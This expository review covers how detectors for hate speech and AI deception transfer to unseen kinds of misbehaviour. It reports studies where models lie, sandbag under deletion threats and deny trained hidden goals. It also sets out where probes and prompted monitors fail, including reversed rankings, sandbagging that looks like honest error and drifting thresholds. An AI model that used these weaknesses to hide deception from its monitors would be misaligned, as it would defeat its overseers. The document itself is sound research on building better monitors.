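Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, built a dataset for this kind of test. They used keywords to collect 100,000 English and 100,000 Turkish tweets, divided equally among religion, gender, race, politics and sports. Students labelled each tweet as hate, offensive or normal. The period, the collection method and the pool of labellers were the same for all five topics, so differences in transfer are mostly due to the topics.

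For English, they fine-tuned BERT on 18,000 tweets about one topic at a time and tested it on each of the five. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training topic and a column for each test topic. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the three classes in proportion to their size. Toraman and colleagues published the scores outside the diagonal as ratios, so the values here are approximate:

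| Trained on | Religion | Gender | Race | Politics | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | **0.80** | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gender | 0.81 | **0.80** | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Race | 0.80 | 0.74 | **0.82** | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Politics | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.78 | **0.81** | 0.84 |
| Sports | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | **0.85** |

The diagonal holds the in-distribution scores. There are two ways to compare another cell with it. If M(S,T) is the score of a detector trained on topic S and tested on topic T, then

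recovery = M(S,T) / M(T,T)

decay = (M(S,T) − M(S,S)) / M(S,S)

Recovery compares a detector's score on a test topic with the score of a detector trained on that topic, which is on the diagonal of the same column. Decay compares it with the same detector's score on its own training topic, which is on the diagonal of the same row. The detector trained on sports recovers 99% of the score on politics, but its decay there is 6%. Both figures are correct because political tweets are harder to classify than sports tweets, and the sports detector classifies them almost as well as a detector trained on politics. As with Swamy and colleagues' results, comparing scores within a column is fairer.

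Transfer between topics can work better in one direction than the other. The gender detector does about as well on every other topic as it does on gender, but detectors trained on other topics recover only 91% of its score on gender. Across all pairs of topics, detectors recover an average of 96% of the score in English and 92% in Turkish. The lowest figure is 84%, for a Turkish detector trained on sports and tested on politics.

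Transfer between topics may be less complete than these figures suggest, because weighted F1 gives little weight to rare classes. Normal tweets make up 66% of the English data, so a detector that called every tweet normal would score 0.52. Only 7% of the tweets are hateful, so if the F1 for hate fell from 1 to 0 on a new topic, that class would lower the weighted score by only about 0.07. A detector could therefore have a recovery of 92% and still seriously fail to find hate.

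The shared collection method also makes the test easier. Toraman and colleagues tried two existing detectors on their English tweets without further training. HateXplain, trained partly on tweets, had a weighted F1 of 0.77, against 0.82 for BERT fine-tuned on the new data. HateBERT, trained on Reddit messages, scored 0.49 on the simpler task of separating hateful and offensive tweets from normal ones, where fine-tuned BERT scored 0.86. Changing the dataset could thus lower scores far more than changing the topic within one dataset. A held-out category is a convincing stand-in for novel misbehaviour only if it also comes from a source the detector has not seen.

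Later work with a stricter measure found much larger losses. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) built a separate set of posts for each of ten target groups, such as Jews, women and Asian people. They took equal amounts of hate from four datasets for each group, so no group was tied to one source. A smaller version of BERT often scored an F1 above 0.70 on hate against the group it was trained on but below 0.40 on hate against another. Hateful posts made up 30% of the data, so flagging every post would have given an F1 of 0.46, which is better than the model did in those cases.

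Some of the loss may be due to differences in the amount of training data. The training set for hate against women had 27,960 posts, and the one for hate against Christians had 1,816. A weak row in a transfer matrix can mean just that the detector had too few training examples. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) gives a similar reason why training on Indonesian helps with Malay more than training on Malay helps with Indonesian.

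Detectors trained on groups from the same demographic category also showed similar patterns of loss, and the groups formed three clusters, for race, religion and gender. Yoder and colleagues then trained one detector per cluster. The race and religion detectors transferred worst to gender, which matches the weak gender column in the matrix above. Transfer between race and religion was better, perhaps because hateful posts often conflate the two, for example by treating Muslims and Arabs as one group.

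### Lie detectors trained on half the kinds of lie

Hopkins and colleagues applied the same idea to AI models that lie. They wanted to know whether earlier lie detectors had failed because of off-policy training data, so they collected about 200,000 labelled examples of models' own answers, in 12 settings and from eight model families. The main kinds of lie were these:

| Kind of lie | Source of pressure | What the model does |
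|---|---|---|
| Factual | a role with a motive to mislead, such as a family's publicist | contradicts a fact that it states correctly when asked neutrally |
| Sandbagging | a threat to delete the model if its chess rating rises too high, or a harmful request | picks a worse move, gives a wrong answer or denies an ability |
| Unfaithful reasoning | earlier examples in which a star marks the right answer | chooses a wrong answer with a star, and gives a reason that leaves out the star |
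| Roleplay | a request to continue a conspiracy essay or defend a company | makes false claims in character |
| Sycophancy | a user who states a mistaken opinion | agrees, against its own stated belief |

To establish that an answer was a lie, they first asked the model the question without pressure and recorded what it appeared to believe. They then asked again under pressure and treated an answer that contradicted the recorded belief as a candidate lie. In the factual settings, they also challenged the model to see whether it would stand by its answer. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the candidates with access to the correct answers and other background information.

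The judge changed about 25% of the labels, mostly in the sycophancy settings, where the first method had counted any shift towards the user's opinion as a lie. Models sometimes change their answers at random, and about as many of these random changes may go against the user as with them. The judge has been only lightly tested. One researcher labelled about ten examples of each kind, and GPT-5 agreed with her on all the sycophancy examples but on only 70% of those with unfaithful reasoning.

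Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on half the types of lie and tested them on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than the same models achieved with a prompt alone. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

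Random label errors do not easily explain the gap. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong at random, a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 − e. A score of 0.95 on the trained types therefore implies that at most about 5% of their labels are randomly wrong. That is far too few to reduce the score on the held-out types to 0.75, unless the labels on those types were much worse. Systematic errors could matter more. For instance, if the labels treat every agreement with a mistaken user as a lie, a detector can learn to flag agreement, which will raise its score on other sycophancy data and lower it everywhere else.

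#### Which kinds transferred

Training a detector on one form of sycophancy helped it detect other forms. Training on cases where a model falsely denied that it could read or draw ASCII art helped the detector catch sandbagging at chess, which also involves a false claim of inability. When the training data had no such claims, sandbagging was almost impossible to detect. Training on factual lies did not help with roleplay.

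Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories did. This would explain why sandbagging was hard to detect. A factual lie contains a false claim about the world, which a detector can check. A model that sandbags at chess names a legal but inferior move, which looks like an honest mistake in the transcript. A detector trained to flag false or evasive statements would therefore miss it. But this is an interpretation of the pattern, and the experiments did not test it directly.

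#### Prompted detectors on the same lies

Large prompted detectors did very well on these lies. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about its own transcripts, while Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question. These scores are only loosely comparable, because each model judged its own lies and some models may lie more obviously than others. Qwen3-235B's scores also left so little room for improvement that experiments with fine-tuning it were inconclusive. The failure to transfer is therefore established only for the Gemma models, which Hopkins and colleagues trained by adjusting a small set of added weights.

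A prompted detector can fail on unfamiliar lies too. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI entered a lie detection competition with two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The organisers' prompted judge had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 on Iris, but 0.53 to 0.61 on Notus. EleutherAI raised the Notus scores to between 0.86 and 0.92 by splitting the judge's task into steps, such as having the judge answer the question before reading the suspect's reply. But the team made many submissions to the leaderboard while developing this method, so Notus was no longer a test on unfamiliar data.

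Another of EleutherAI's experiments suggests why prompted judges succeed. The team collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma-3-27B could reliably answer and 60 that it could not, and paired every question with the same reply, an apology saying that the model did not know. The reply gave no clue to whether it was true, but three judge models still separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models can often answer the same questions, so a judge can use its own knowledge to estimate what another model knows. This will not help when a lie concerns the other model's goals, or anything else the judge has no knowledge of.

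#### Three explanations for the gap

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the failure to transfer. One is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the setting with the stars, one process inside the model may select the answer and another may write the explanation, with no information passing between them. The model would then be inventing a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one, and a detector built from the same model could not learn to report a cause it cannot observe. Some detectors missed unfaithful reasoning even after training on it, which supports this explanation. It fits sandbagging less well, because the motive there is explicit in the prompt.

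Some of the labelled lies may also be unintentional, since an unsure model may give way to a user's opinion without planning to mislead. The labels were especially unstable for self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a statement differently when it appears to be its own. The judge changed 46% of those labels.

The remaining explanation is that the context can change what a model believes. A model playing a company's spokesperson may represent the company's story as true while in that role. Its answer would then contradict what it believes in a neutral context without being a lie, and a detector trained on such cases would learn to recognise a change of role.

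Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in *Telling FIBS* that fits this last idea. They trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, their probe flagged 94% of the false denials, with a 2% false positive rate. It flagged only 2% of the model's denials when the prompt identified the user as a free customer, although the denial was the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not believe it has the goal of promoting the company when talking to free customers. The probe may instead have missed the lie, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

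Under all three explanations, a detector can do very well on familiar types of misbehaviour by learning their surface features, but the remedies differ. If the first explanation is right, a separate model should make a better detector than the model being monitored. Under either of the other two, the labels need to change before any detector can improve.

### Probes for deception

Results for probes range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using two simple datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other used short roleplays. They tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations, and AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. These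 scores are more impressive than the same scores from an in-distribution test because they measure transfer to new kinds of deception.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat. *Did you lie?* corrects the figure for the roleplaying test from 96% to 73.2%. The released code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, but the probe judges a response by its average score over tokens. The corrected figure uses a threshold set from those averages. The correction does not affect the AUROC values.

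The same kind of probe did much worse on lies that came from training. *Did you lie?* trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations or acting on a secret belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. It fitted a new probe to each model. The median AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.91 on lies that the original models told under instruction. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest cases left unflagged, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Poor ranking therefore explains only part of the fall, and a badly placed threshold explains much of the rest.

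The probe had trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained to tell it or only instructed to. In a control experiment, the team gave an ordinary model the gender secret as an instruction in its system prompt, without any training, and the probe's AUROC was 0.68. A different probe, trained on answers to the question "did you lie?", had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on the instructed model and did worse on the trained one, so the model's training seems to have made the difference for that probe.

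#### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie. It combines lies that models tell under instruction or pressure with lies that researchers trained them to tell. *Did you lie?* reports that balanced accuracy was near 0.5 in many of the settings, both for probes and for detectors that ask the model unrelated questions and examine its answers.

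Some of the labels are open to dispute. In one setting, a model counts as lying if it answers a question about dangerous knowledge correctly in a neutral context but wrongly when the question sounds harmful. *Did you lie?* used another model to check the Llama-3.3-70B examples from this setting, and it disagreed with the label on 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Detectors' scores also depend on how a lie is defined. Liars' Bench counts any statement that the model believes to be false. As EleutherAI points out, this includes a reply that says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that a deceptive answer will follow, and then places the city in Luxembourg. A detector that didn't flag this reply would score lower, even though the reply wouldn't mislead any reader.

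#### A ranking that reversed

In 2026 another researcher tested probes on three of the datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released (roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging). The study used five much smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, which makes 30 transfers in total. Mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 transfers.

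That average is close to chance, but it includes five results far below chance. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of 0.157, 0.186, 0.205, 0.221 and 0.273, so all five tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. The other 25 results have a mean of only 0.52, so transfer was poor in general even without this pair.

A reversed ranking is more dangerous to an operator than a random one. With an AUROC of 0.157, and bell-shaped scores as before, a threshold that flags 5% of honest answers flags about 0.1% of deceptive ones, whereas a monitor that guesses at random would flag 5% of both. If staff review the highest scores first, the lies tend to be near the bottom of the queue. Lowering the threshold mostly adds false alarms until the monitor flags nearly everything.

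Reversing the scores would have given AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84 on sandbagging. But an operator would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know that the scores needed reversing, and by then the category would no longer be unknown. Reversing the scores would also make the monitor fail on the roleplaying data, where it had worked. If real traffic contains both kinds of deception, the monitor will fail on one of them whether or not the scores are reversed.

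The test is weak evidence about larger models for two reasons. The roleplaying data are free-form conversations and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so the test changed the format as well as the category. Even the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had an AUROC of at least 0.99 within the sandbagging data, and such a high score from such a small model suggests a shortcut. The probe may have learned a feature of style or format that accompanies deception in one dataset and honesty in the other.

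The researcher also reused responses from Llama-3.3-70B instead of having the small models write their own, and recorded the small models' activations as they processed the text. A small model may be unable to identify which chess-like puzzle or science question the larger one got wrong on purpose, so its activations may contain no sign of deception. The results therefore do not contradict those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who tested the model that had produced the deception and also used different training data. Running the full set of transfers on the 70B model would be the fairest comparison.

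Reversals also occur with larger models. After the competition, EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes, built for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, on a varied collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but had a statistically significant reversal on at least one. The team's final entry used a probe only when the transcript included tool use and the prompted judge had found no factual claim to check.

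#### Better results from broader training

The newest evidence is more encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 families of false statements, nearly all of which contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript. They then tested the probes on eight models that denied having a hidden goal, where nothing in the conversation reveals the lie. Seven of these models came from the *Did you lie?* project. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret belief about the user's gender.

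The exception was a model trained to underperform at mathematics, for which the AUROC was 0.63. Sandbagging was again the hardest case, but perhaps for a different reason. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not be aware of its habit when someone only asks about it. When the conversation included an example of the model underperforming, AUROC rose to 0.93. If this explanation is right, a probe may be more useful for monitoring a model at work than for questioning it beforehand.

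A simple baseline did just as well as the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how strongly it favoured "yes" or "no". This baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for their most complex probe. For most of these models, then, the information was available from the model's preference between two words, so the probes' success does not show that they found information hidden deeper in the model.

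### Which categories to hold out

The result can depend on how broadly the held-out category is defined. If Hopkins and colleagues had held out only chess sandbagging and kept other false claims of inability in training, their detectors would have seemed able to catch a new kind of lie. If they had held out every such claim, the same detectors would have seemed nearly useless. Neither definition is wrong, but only the broader one resembles meeting a kind of misbehaviour that nobody anticipated.

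A transfer matrix can help to draw the boundaries between kinds. If a detector trained on one category recovers most of the in-category score on another, the two are closely related, and an evaluator should hold them out together. In Yoder and colleagues' data, this would mean holding out all hate against racial groups at once, since training on hate against one race may help a detector recognise hate against another. The score must be sensitive to the rare class, as F1 on hateful posts is. Weighted F1 would put nearly all of Toraman and colleagues' topics in one group.

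The split also determines how much variety is left for training. Leaving out one category at a time preserves most of it, and is closest to the position of a developer who has trained on every known kind of misbehaviour. Training on half the categories is a harder test, but the score depends more on which half is chosen. There are 924 ways to choose six categories out of twelve, and the score will be higher when similar categories are divided between training and testing. An evaluator who uses halves should therefore repeat the test with several splits.

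Categories of misbehaviour often differ in more than the behaviour itself. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a benchmark that separates these differences. Some of its tests combine a new target with familiar kinds of threat or insult, some combine a familiar target with new kinds, and others make everything new. Evaluators of lie detectors could similarly use free-form and multiple-choice versions of both factual lies and sandbagging, and vary the behaviour and the format separately. This would make a reversal like the one in the small models much easier to interpret.

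The wording of a question can also reveal the held-out category. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question. In one set of tests, where a model secretly pursued a second task while working on a computer, the researchers asked about "a hidden side task", which a developer who had not foreseen hidden tasks would not have done. They chose this specific question because broader ones caused false alarms in long transcripts. In a second set of tests, they asked only whether the model had done anything the user had not requested, and the probes still did well. The results with the broader question are a better guide to how the probes would perform on unforeseen misbehaviour.

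Even a perfect record on held-out categories supports only a modest claim, because there are so few of them. If a detector passes on all ten held-out categories, and new kinds of misbehaviour are random draws from the same population, it could still fail on up to 26% of new kinds at the 95% confidence level (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Having thousands of examples per category does not reduce this figure, since it depends on the number of categories. The assumption of random draws is also generous, because researchers can only hold out kinds of misbehaviour they have already thought of.

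## Testing on a random sample of real traffic and setting the threshold

A random sample of real traffic can include kinds of abuse that no researcher thought to hold out. Each kind also appears in the sample about as often as it does in real traffic, whereas researchers who build a test set decide, often unintentionally, what share of its posts are abusive. The drawback is having to label so many harmless posts.

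In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a sample from Twitter. They started with all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and removed retweets. They then drew 240,000 tweets at random: 20,000 in each of eight languages, including Arabic, English, German and Turkish, and another 20,000 from each of four countries whose users tweet mostly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). An earlier project had captured the tweets ten minutes after posting, so Twitter had had little time to delete any.

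Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the label. They first practised on older posts until their agreement reached 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A hateful tweet had to attack or threaten someone for a characteristic such as gender or race, and political groups counted as targets. Insults and swearing without such a target counted only as offensive. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets are neutral, so this figure is weak evidence of how well they agreed on hate.

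On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese.

### Scores on HateCheck, academic datasets and HateDay

Tonneau and colleagues tested detectors that anyone could use: up to five fine-tuned detectors per language or country, two prompted small language models, and Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of comments. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

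The detectors' mean average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, 40% on a sample of pooled academic datasets, and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of artificial sentences.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the sentences in *HateCheck* to expose specific weaknesses in hate speech detectors. The sentences are divided into 29 functional tests, each of which checks one ability. Eighteen tests contain hate in a particular form, such as a threat, a slur or a deliberate misspelling. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants". The researchers produced most of the 3,728 sentences by inserting the names of seven groups into templates. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) applies the same method to ten languages, with 25 tests for Mandarin and 27 for each of the others.

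When Röttger and colleagues tried Perspective in December 2020, it classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It caught every direct threat, but it also flagged 96% of sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 84% of those that quote hate in order to condemn it. A developer can act on results like these, for instance by adding examples of negation to the training data.

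A high score is less informative. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that the detector lacks one particular weakness, not that it will work well in general. The test sentences average about nine words and have no surrounding conversation. The researchers also discarded any sentence on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, so the set lacks the ambiguous cases that are common in real traffic. A single score for the whole set can also hide a serious fault. Because 68.8% of the English sentences are hateful, random guessing has an average precision of about 69%. In the 2020 test, 79% of Perspective's flags were correct even though it flagged more than half of the harmless sentences.

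The two datasets also define hate differently. HateCheck includes "Death to all capitalists" as a harmless example because capitalists are not a protected group, while HateDay includes "Greens are vermin" as a hateful one. Even a detector that follows HateCheck's definition perfectly will therefore miss some of what HateDay's annotators labelled as hate.

### Precision when the target is rare

Much of the difference between these scores is a matter of arithmetic. If π is the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

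precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Take a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and give it 10 million cases:

| Prevalence | True cases | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 5,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 250,000 | 94% |
| 0.7% (hate in HateDay) | 70,000 | 56,000 | 496,500 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 80 | about 500,000 | 0.016% |

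The detector is equally good in all three rows. The last row could describe a monitor looking for a rare kind of sabotage in AI agents' transcripts. Reviewers would read about 6,250 flagged transcripts for each real case they found. For one flag in ten to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0072%, or one false alarm in about 14,000 harmless transcripts.

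Recall can drop steeply well before that point. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on transcripts of AI agents that use software tools. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Halving the false-alarm rate cut recall by two thirds. Even 1% is more than a hundred times the rate in the example above.

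### Separating prevalence from failure to transfer

Average precision combines the precision at every threshold, so it too falls when positives become rarer. We can estimate the drop by assuming that the scores of hateful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width. Perspective had an average precision of 95.1% on the English HateCheck, where 68.8% of sentences are hateful. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90. The same curves give an average precision of about 11% when 0.4% of posts are hateful, as in HateDay's English sample. Perspective's measured average precision on that sample was 10.1%, plus or minus 3.5 points. The change in prevalence could therefore explain the whole drop, even if Perspective ranked posts equally well on both datasets.

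The drop from the academic datasets is harder to break down, because Tonneau and colleagues report neither AUROC nor the share of hate in the pooled data. Under the same assumption, a detector that scores 9.4% at a prevalence of 0.7% would score 40% on a dataset where about 6% of posts are hateful. The datasets from Davidson and colleagues and from Founta and colleagues are close to that prevalence, but others, such as HatEval, are far above it. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate real-world performance. That is true of the precision a moderator would see, but the averages alone do not show that the detectors rank real tweets any worse.

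Comparing two detectors on the same pair of test sets gives better evidence, since both face the same change in prevalence. These are their average precisions, with 95% margins for HateDay:

| Language | Detector | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | RoBERTuito (public, fine-tuned) | 72.6% | 8.2% ± 1.6 |
| Spanish | Perspective | 50.9% | 34.1% ± 6.2 |
| Indonesian | DeHateBERT (public, fine-tuned) | 90.2% | 3.5% ± 2.3 |
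| Indonesian | Perspective | 65.5% | 11.1% ± 5.9 |

In Spanish, RoBERTuito was 22 points ahead of Perspective on the academic datasets but 26 points behind it on real tweets. A difference in prevalence can reverse the order of two detectors only if one ranks posts better at the very top of the list and the other ranks them better further down. A more likely explanation is that RoBERTuito's academic score was partly in-distribution, because the pooled data combine all the existing datasets and so probably include posts on which the public detectors were trained. The Indonesian results show the same reversal, but the margins of error overlap slightly.

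A detector's score does not always collapse on a random sample. Perspective's score in French fell only slightly, from 40.1% on academic data to 37.7% on HateDay, although hateful tweets made up less than 2% of the French sample.

The HateDay figures are uncertain because even 20,000 random tweets contain few hateful ones. There were 430 in India and only 31 in Kenya. The two prompted models were also at a disadvantage because they had only four possible scores with which to rank 20,000 tweets. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model about each tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score.

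### Which tweets the detectors got wrong

The most common false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which made up an average of 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, and in the samples from the United States and Kenya, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the ranking. Gröndahl and colleagues had found the same confusion in tests on academic data, but it is a bigger problem in real traffic because offensive tweets are much more common there than hateful ones. Neutral tweets with high scores often quoted someone else's hate, or were replies that readers could not judge without the rest of the conversation.

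Tonneau and colleagues studied the misses, meaning the hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores. Political hate was overrepresented among them in ten of the twelve samples, and hate based on gender in seven. Hate based on religion or race was underrepresented in most samples. Political hate is also much more common in most of the random samples than in academic datasets, which suggests that detectors miss it because they were trained on little of it. Different definitions of hate probably contribute, since a detector trained to treat insults against political groups as harmless would miss the same tweets. Tweets that annotators disagreed on were also more common among the misses.

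Tonneau and colleagues then asked whether covering the right targets matters more than having more data. For each language or country, they measured how closely the mix of targets in academic datasets matched the mix in the random sample. The closeness of this match had a correlation of 0.76 with average precision (p = 0.003). The number of labelled academic posts had a correlation of −0.47 with average precision, which was not significant (p = 0.127).

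The result supports collecting varied data over collecting more of the same, but it is based on only twelve data points. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.33 to 0.93 for the first correlation and −0.82 to 0.14 for the second, so a small benefit from volume remains possible. Prevalence may also explain part of the first correlation, because higher prevalence raises average precision by itself, and India had the highest prevalence and the highest average precision (42.9%). Perspective was the best detector in ten of the twelve samples, but Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw never documented its data sources. We therefore do not know whether the targets covered by academic datasets influenced the detector that produced most of these scores.

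### How much people would have to read

With precision this low, a platform that removed every flagged tweet automatically would mostly remove harmless ones. The alternative is for people to read what the detector flags. The share of all traffic they must read is

share read = πR / precision

Tonneau and colleagues applied this formula to the best detector for each language or country. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets. In one day, 10% was 19,300 tweets in Kenya and 5.1 million in English. At a prevalence of 0.7%, moderators would read about 18 tweets for each hateful one they found. If they read only 1% of tweets, they would catch between 20% and 40% of the hateful ones in most samples, compared with 1% if they picked tweets at random.

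Large platforms can probably do better than these figures because they also have private detectors, user reports and account histories. They may also care more about how many people see hateful posts than about how many exist, and they could have moderators review the most viewed posts first.

AI developers reduce how much people have to read by running several detectors in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers in the company's internal system, beginning with activation probes and a model-based reviewer, before any human response. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes an earlier version in which a language model read the agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people.

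A second layer can remove most false alarms, but it also misses some of the true cases that the first layer caught. Suppose both layers have 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and their errors are independent. In 10 million transcripts with 100 true cases, the first layer would flag about 500,000 harmless transcripts and 80 true cases. Both layers would flag about 25,000 of those harmless transcripts and 64 of the true cases. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an odd but harmless transcript may mislead both layers, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

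### A lie detector with too many false alarms

Review load is also the central problem in FAR.AI's work on using lie detectors during training. When developers train a model on judgements of which answer is better, a reviewer who believes a lie will reward the model for lying. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* examines a method in which a probe scores every answer. Answers above the threshold go to an expensive, reliable reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap one. The method saves money only if the probe flags few honest answers.

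The researchers trained probes on three datasets and used all of them on DolusChat, in which each question has a truthful and a deceptive answer. One set of probes was trained on DolusChat itself. The others were trained on MASK, which has 1,000 examples of models under pressure to deceive, or on TrueFalseFacts, which has 612 simple statements. The table gives the results at the threshold where each probe catches 90% of lies. The last column adds what the precision would be if 1% of answers were lies:

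| Monitored model | Probe's training data | Honest answers flagged | Precision at 1% lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 75% |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 20% |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 6% |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 32% |
| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% | 1% to 2% |

With the Qwen model, the expensive reviewer would have to check about half of the honest answers. Probes failed similarly even when the topic stayed the same. At the settings with the highest recall, probes trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the truthful answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote itself.

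A better choice of threshold would not solve this, because each probe already uses the threshold that gives 90% recall on the new data, DolusChat. The extra false alarms mean that the scores of lies and honest answers overlap more than before, so the probes are less reliable at ranking lies above honest answers.

Whether false alarms do harm depends on what happens after a flag. The researchers also tried a cheaper method that rejects every flagged answer without review. With probes trained on MASK, false positive rates reached roughly 50% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the trained model was no more deceptive than one trained with the standard method. They did not measure whether rejecting so many honest answers made the model worse at other tasks.

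### Why a threshold misfires on new data

A threshold can also fail when the ranking is still good. Perspective's scores run from 0 to 1 and look like probabilities, and researchers have often labelled a text toxic if it scored above a fixed value such as 0.7. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw scaled the scores on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. Even if a score s is an accurate probability on such a dataset, it has to be converted for real traffic:

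real odds = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

When 0.7% of texts are toxic, a text with a score of 0.7 has only a 1.6% chance of being toxic. It would need a score of 0.993 to have a 50% chance.

This conversion assumes that a given score is equally strong evidence everywhere, which is often false. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Any threshold between those scores would flag the English insult and miss the Hindi one. A score's meaning can also change when a provider updates its detector. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

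A simple model shows what can go wrong and what a new threshold can repair. Suppose that the scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful cases follow the same curve, moved up to a mean of 2.49. A threshold of 1.64 then gives the familiar recall of 80% and false positive rate of 5%. Now suppose that scores rise by 1 on new traffic:

| What changed | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
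|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.64 | 80% | 5% |
| All scores rose by 1 | 1.64 (old) | 97% | 26% |
| All scores rose by 1 | 2.64 (reset) | 80% | 5% |
| Only harmless scores rose by 1 | 1.64 (old) | 80% | 26% |
| Only harmless scores rose by 1 | 2.64 (reset) | 44% | 5% |

If all scores moved together, the new threshold completely restores the old performance. If only the harmless scores moved, it restores the false positive rate but nearly halves the recall. An operator who looks only at harmless traffic can't tell which happened, because the false positive rate jumps from 5% to 26% in both cases.

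### Resetting the threshold with unlabelled traffic

Setting the false positive rate needs only harmless examples, and when misbehaviour is rare, almost any random sample of traffic is nearly all harmless. An operator can therefore reset a threshold without labelling thousands of cases:

1. Decide what share of traffic to flag. If staff can read 500 of 1,000,000 transcripts a day, the share is 0.05%.
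2. Score a random sample of recent traffic.
3. Place the threshold at the score that this share of the sample exceeds.
4. Read the flagged cases in the sample, remove any real misbehaviour, and place the threshold again.

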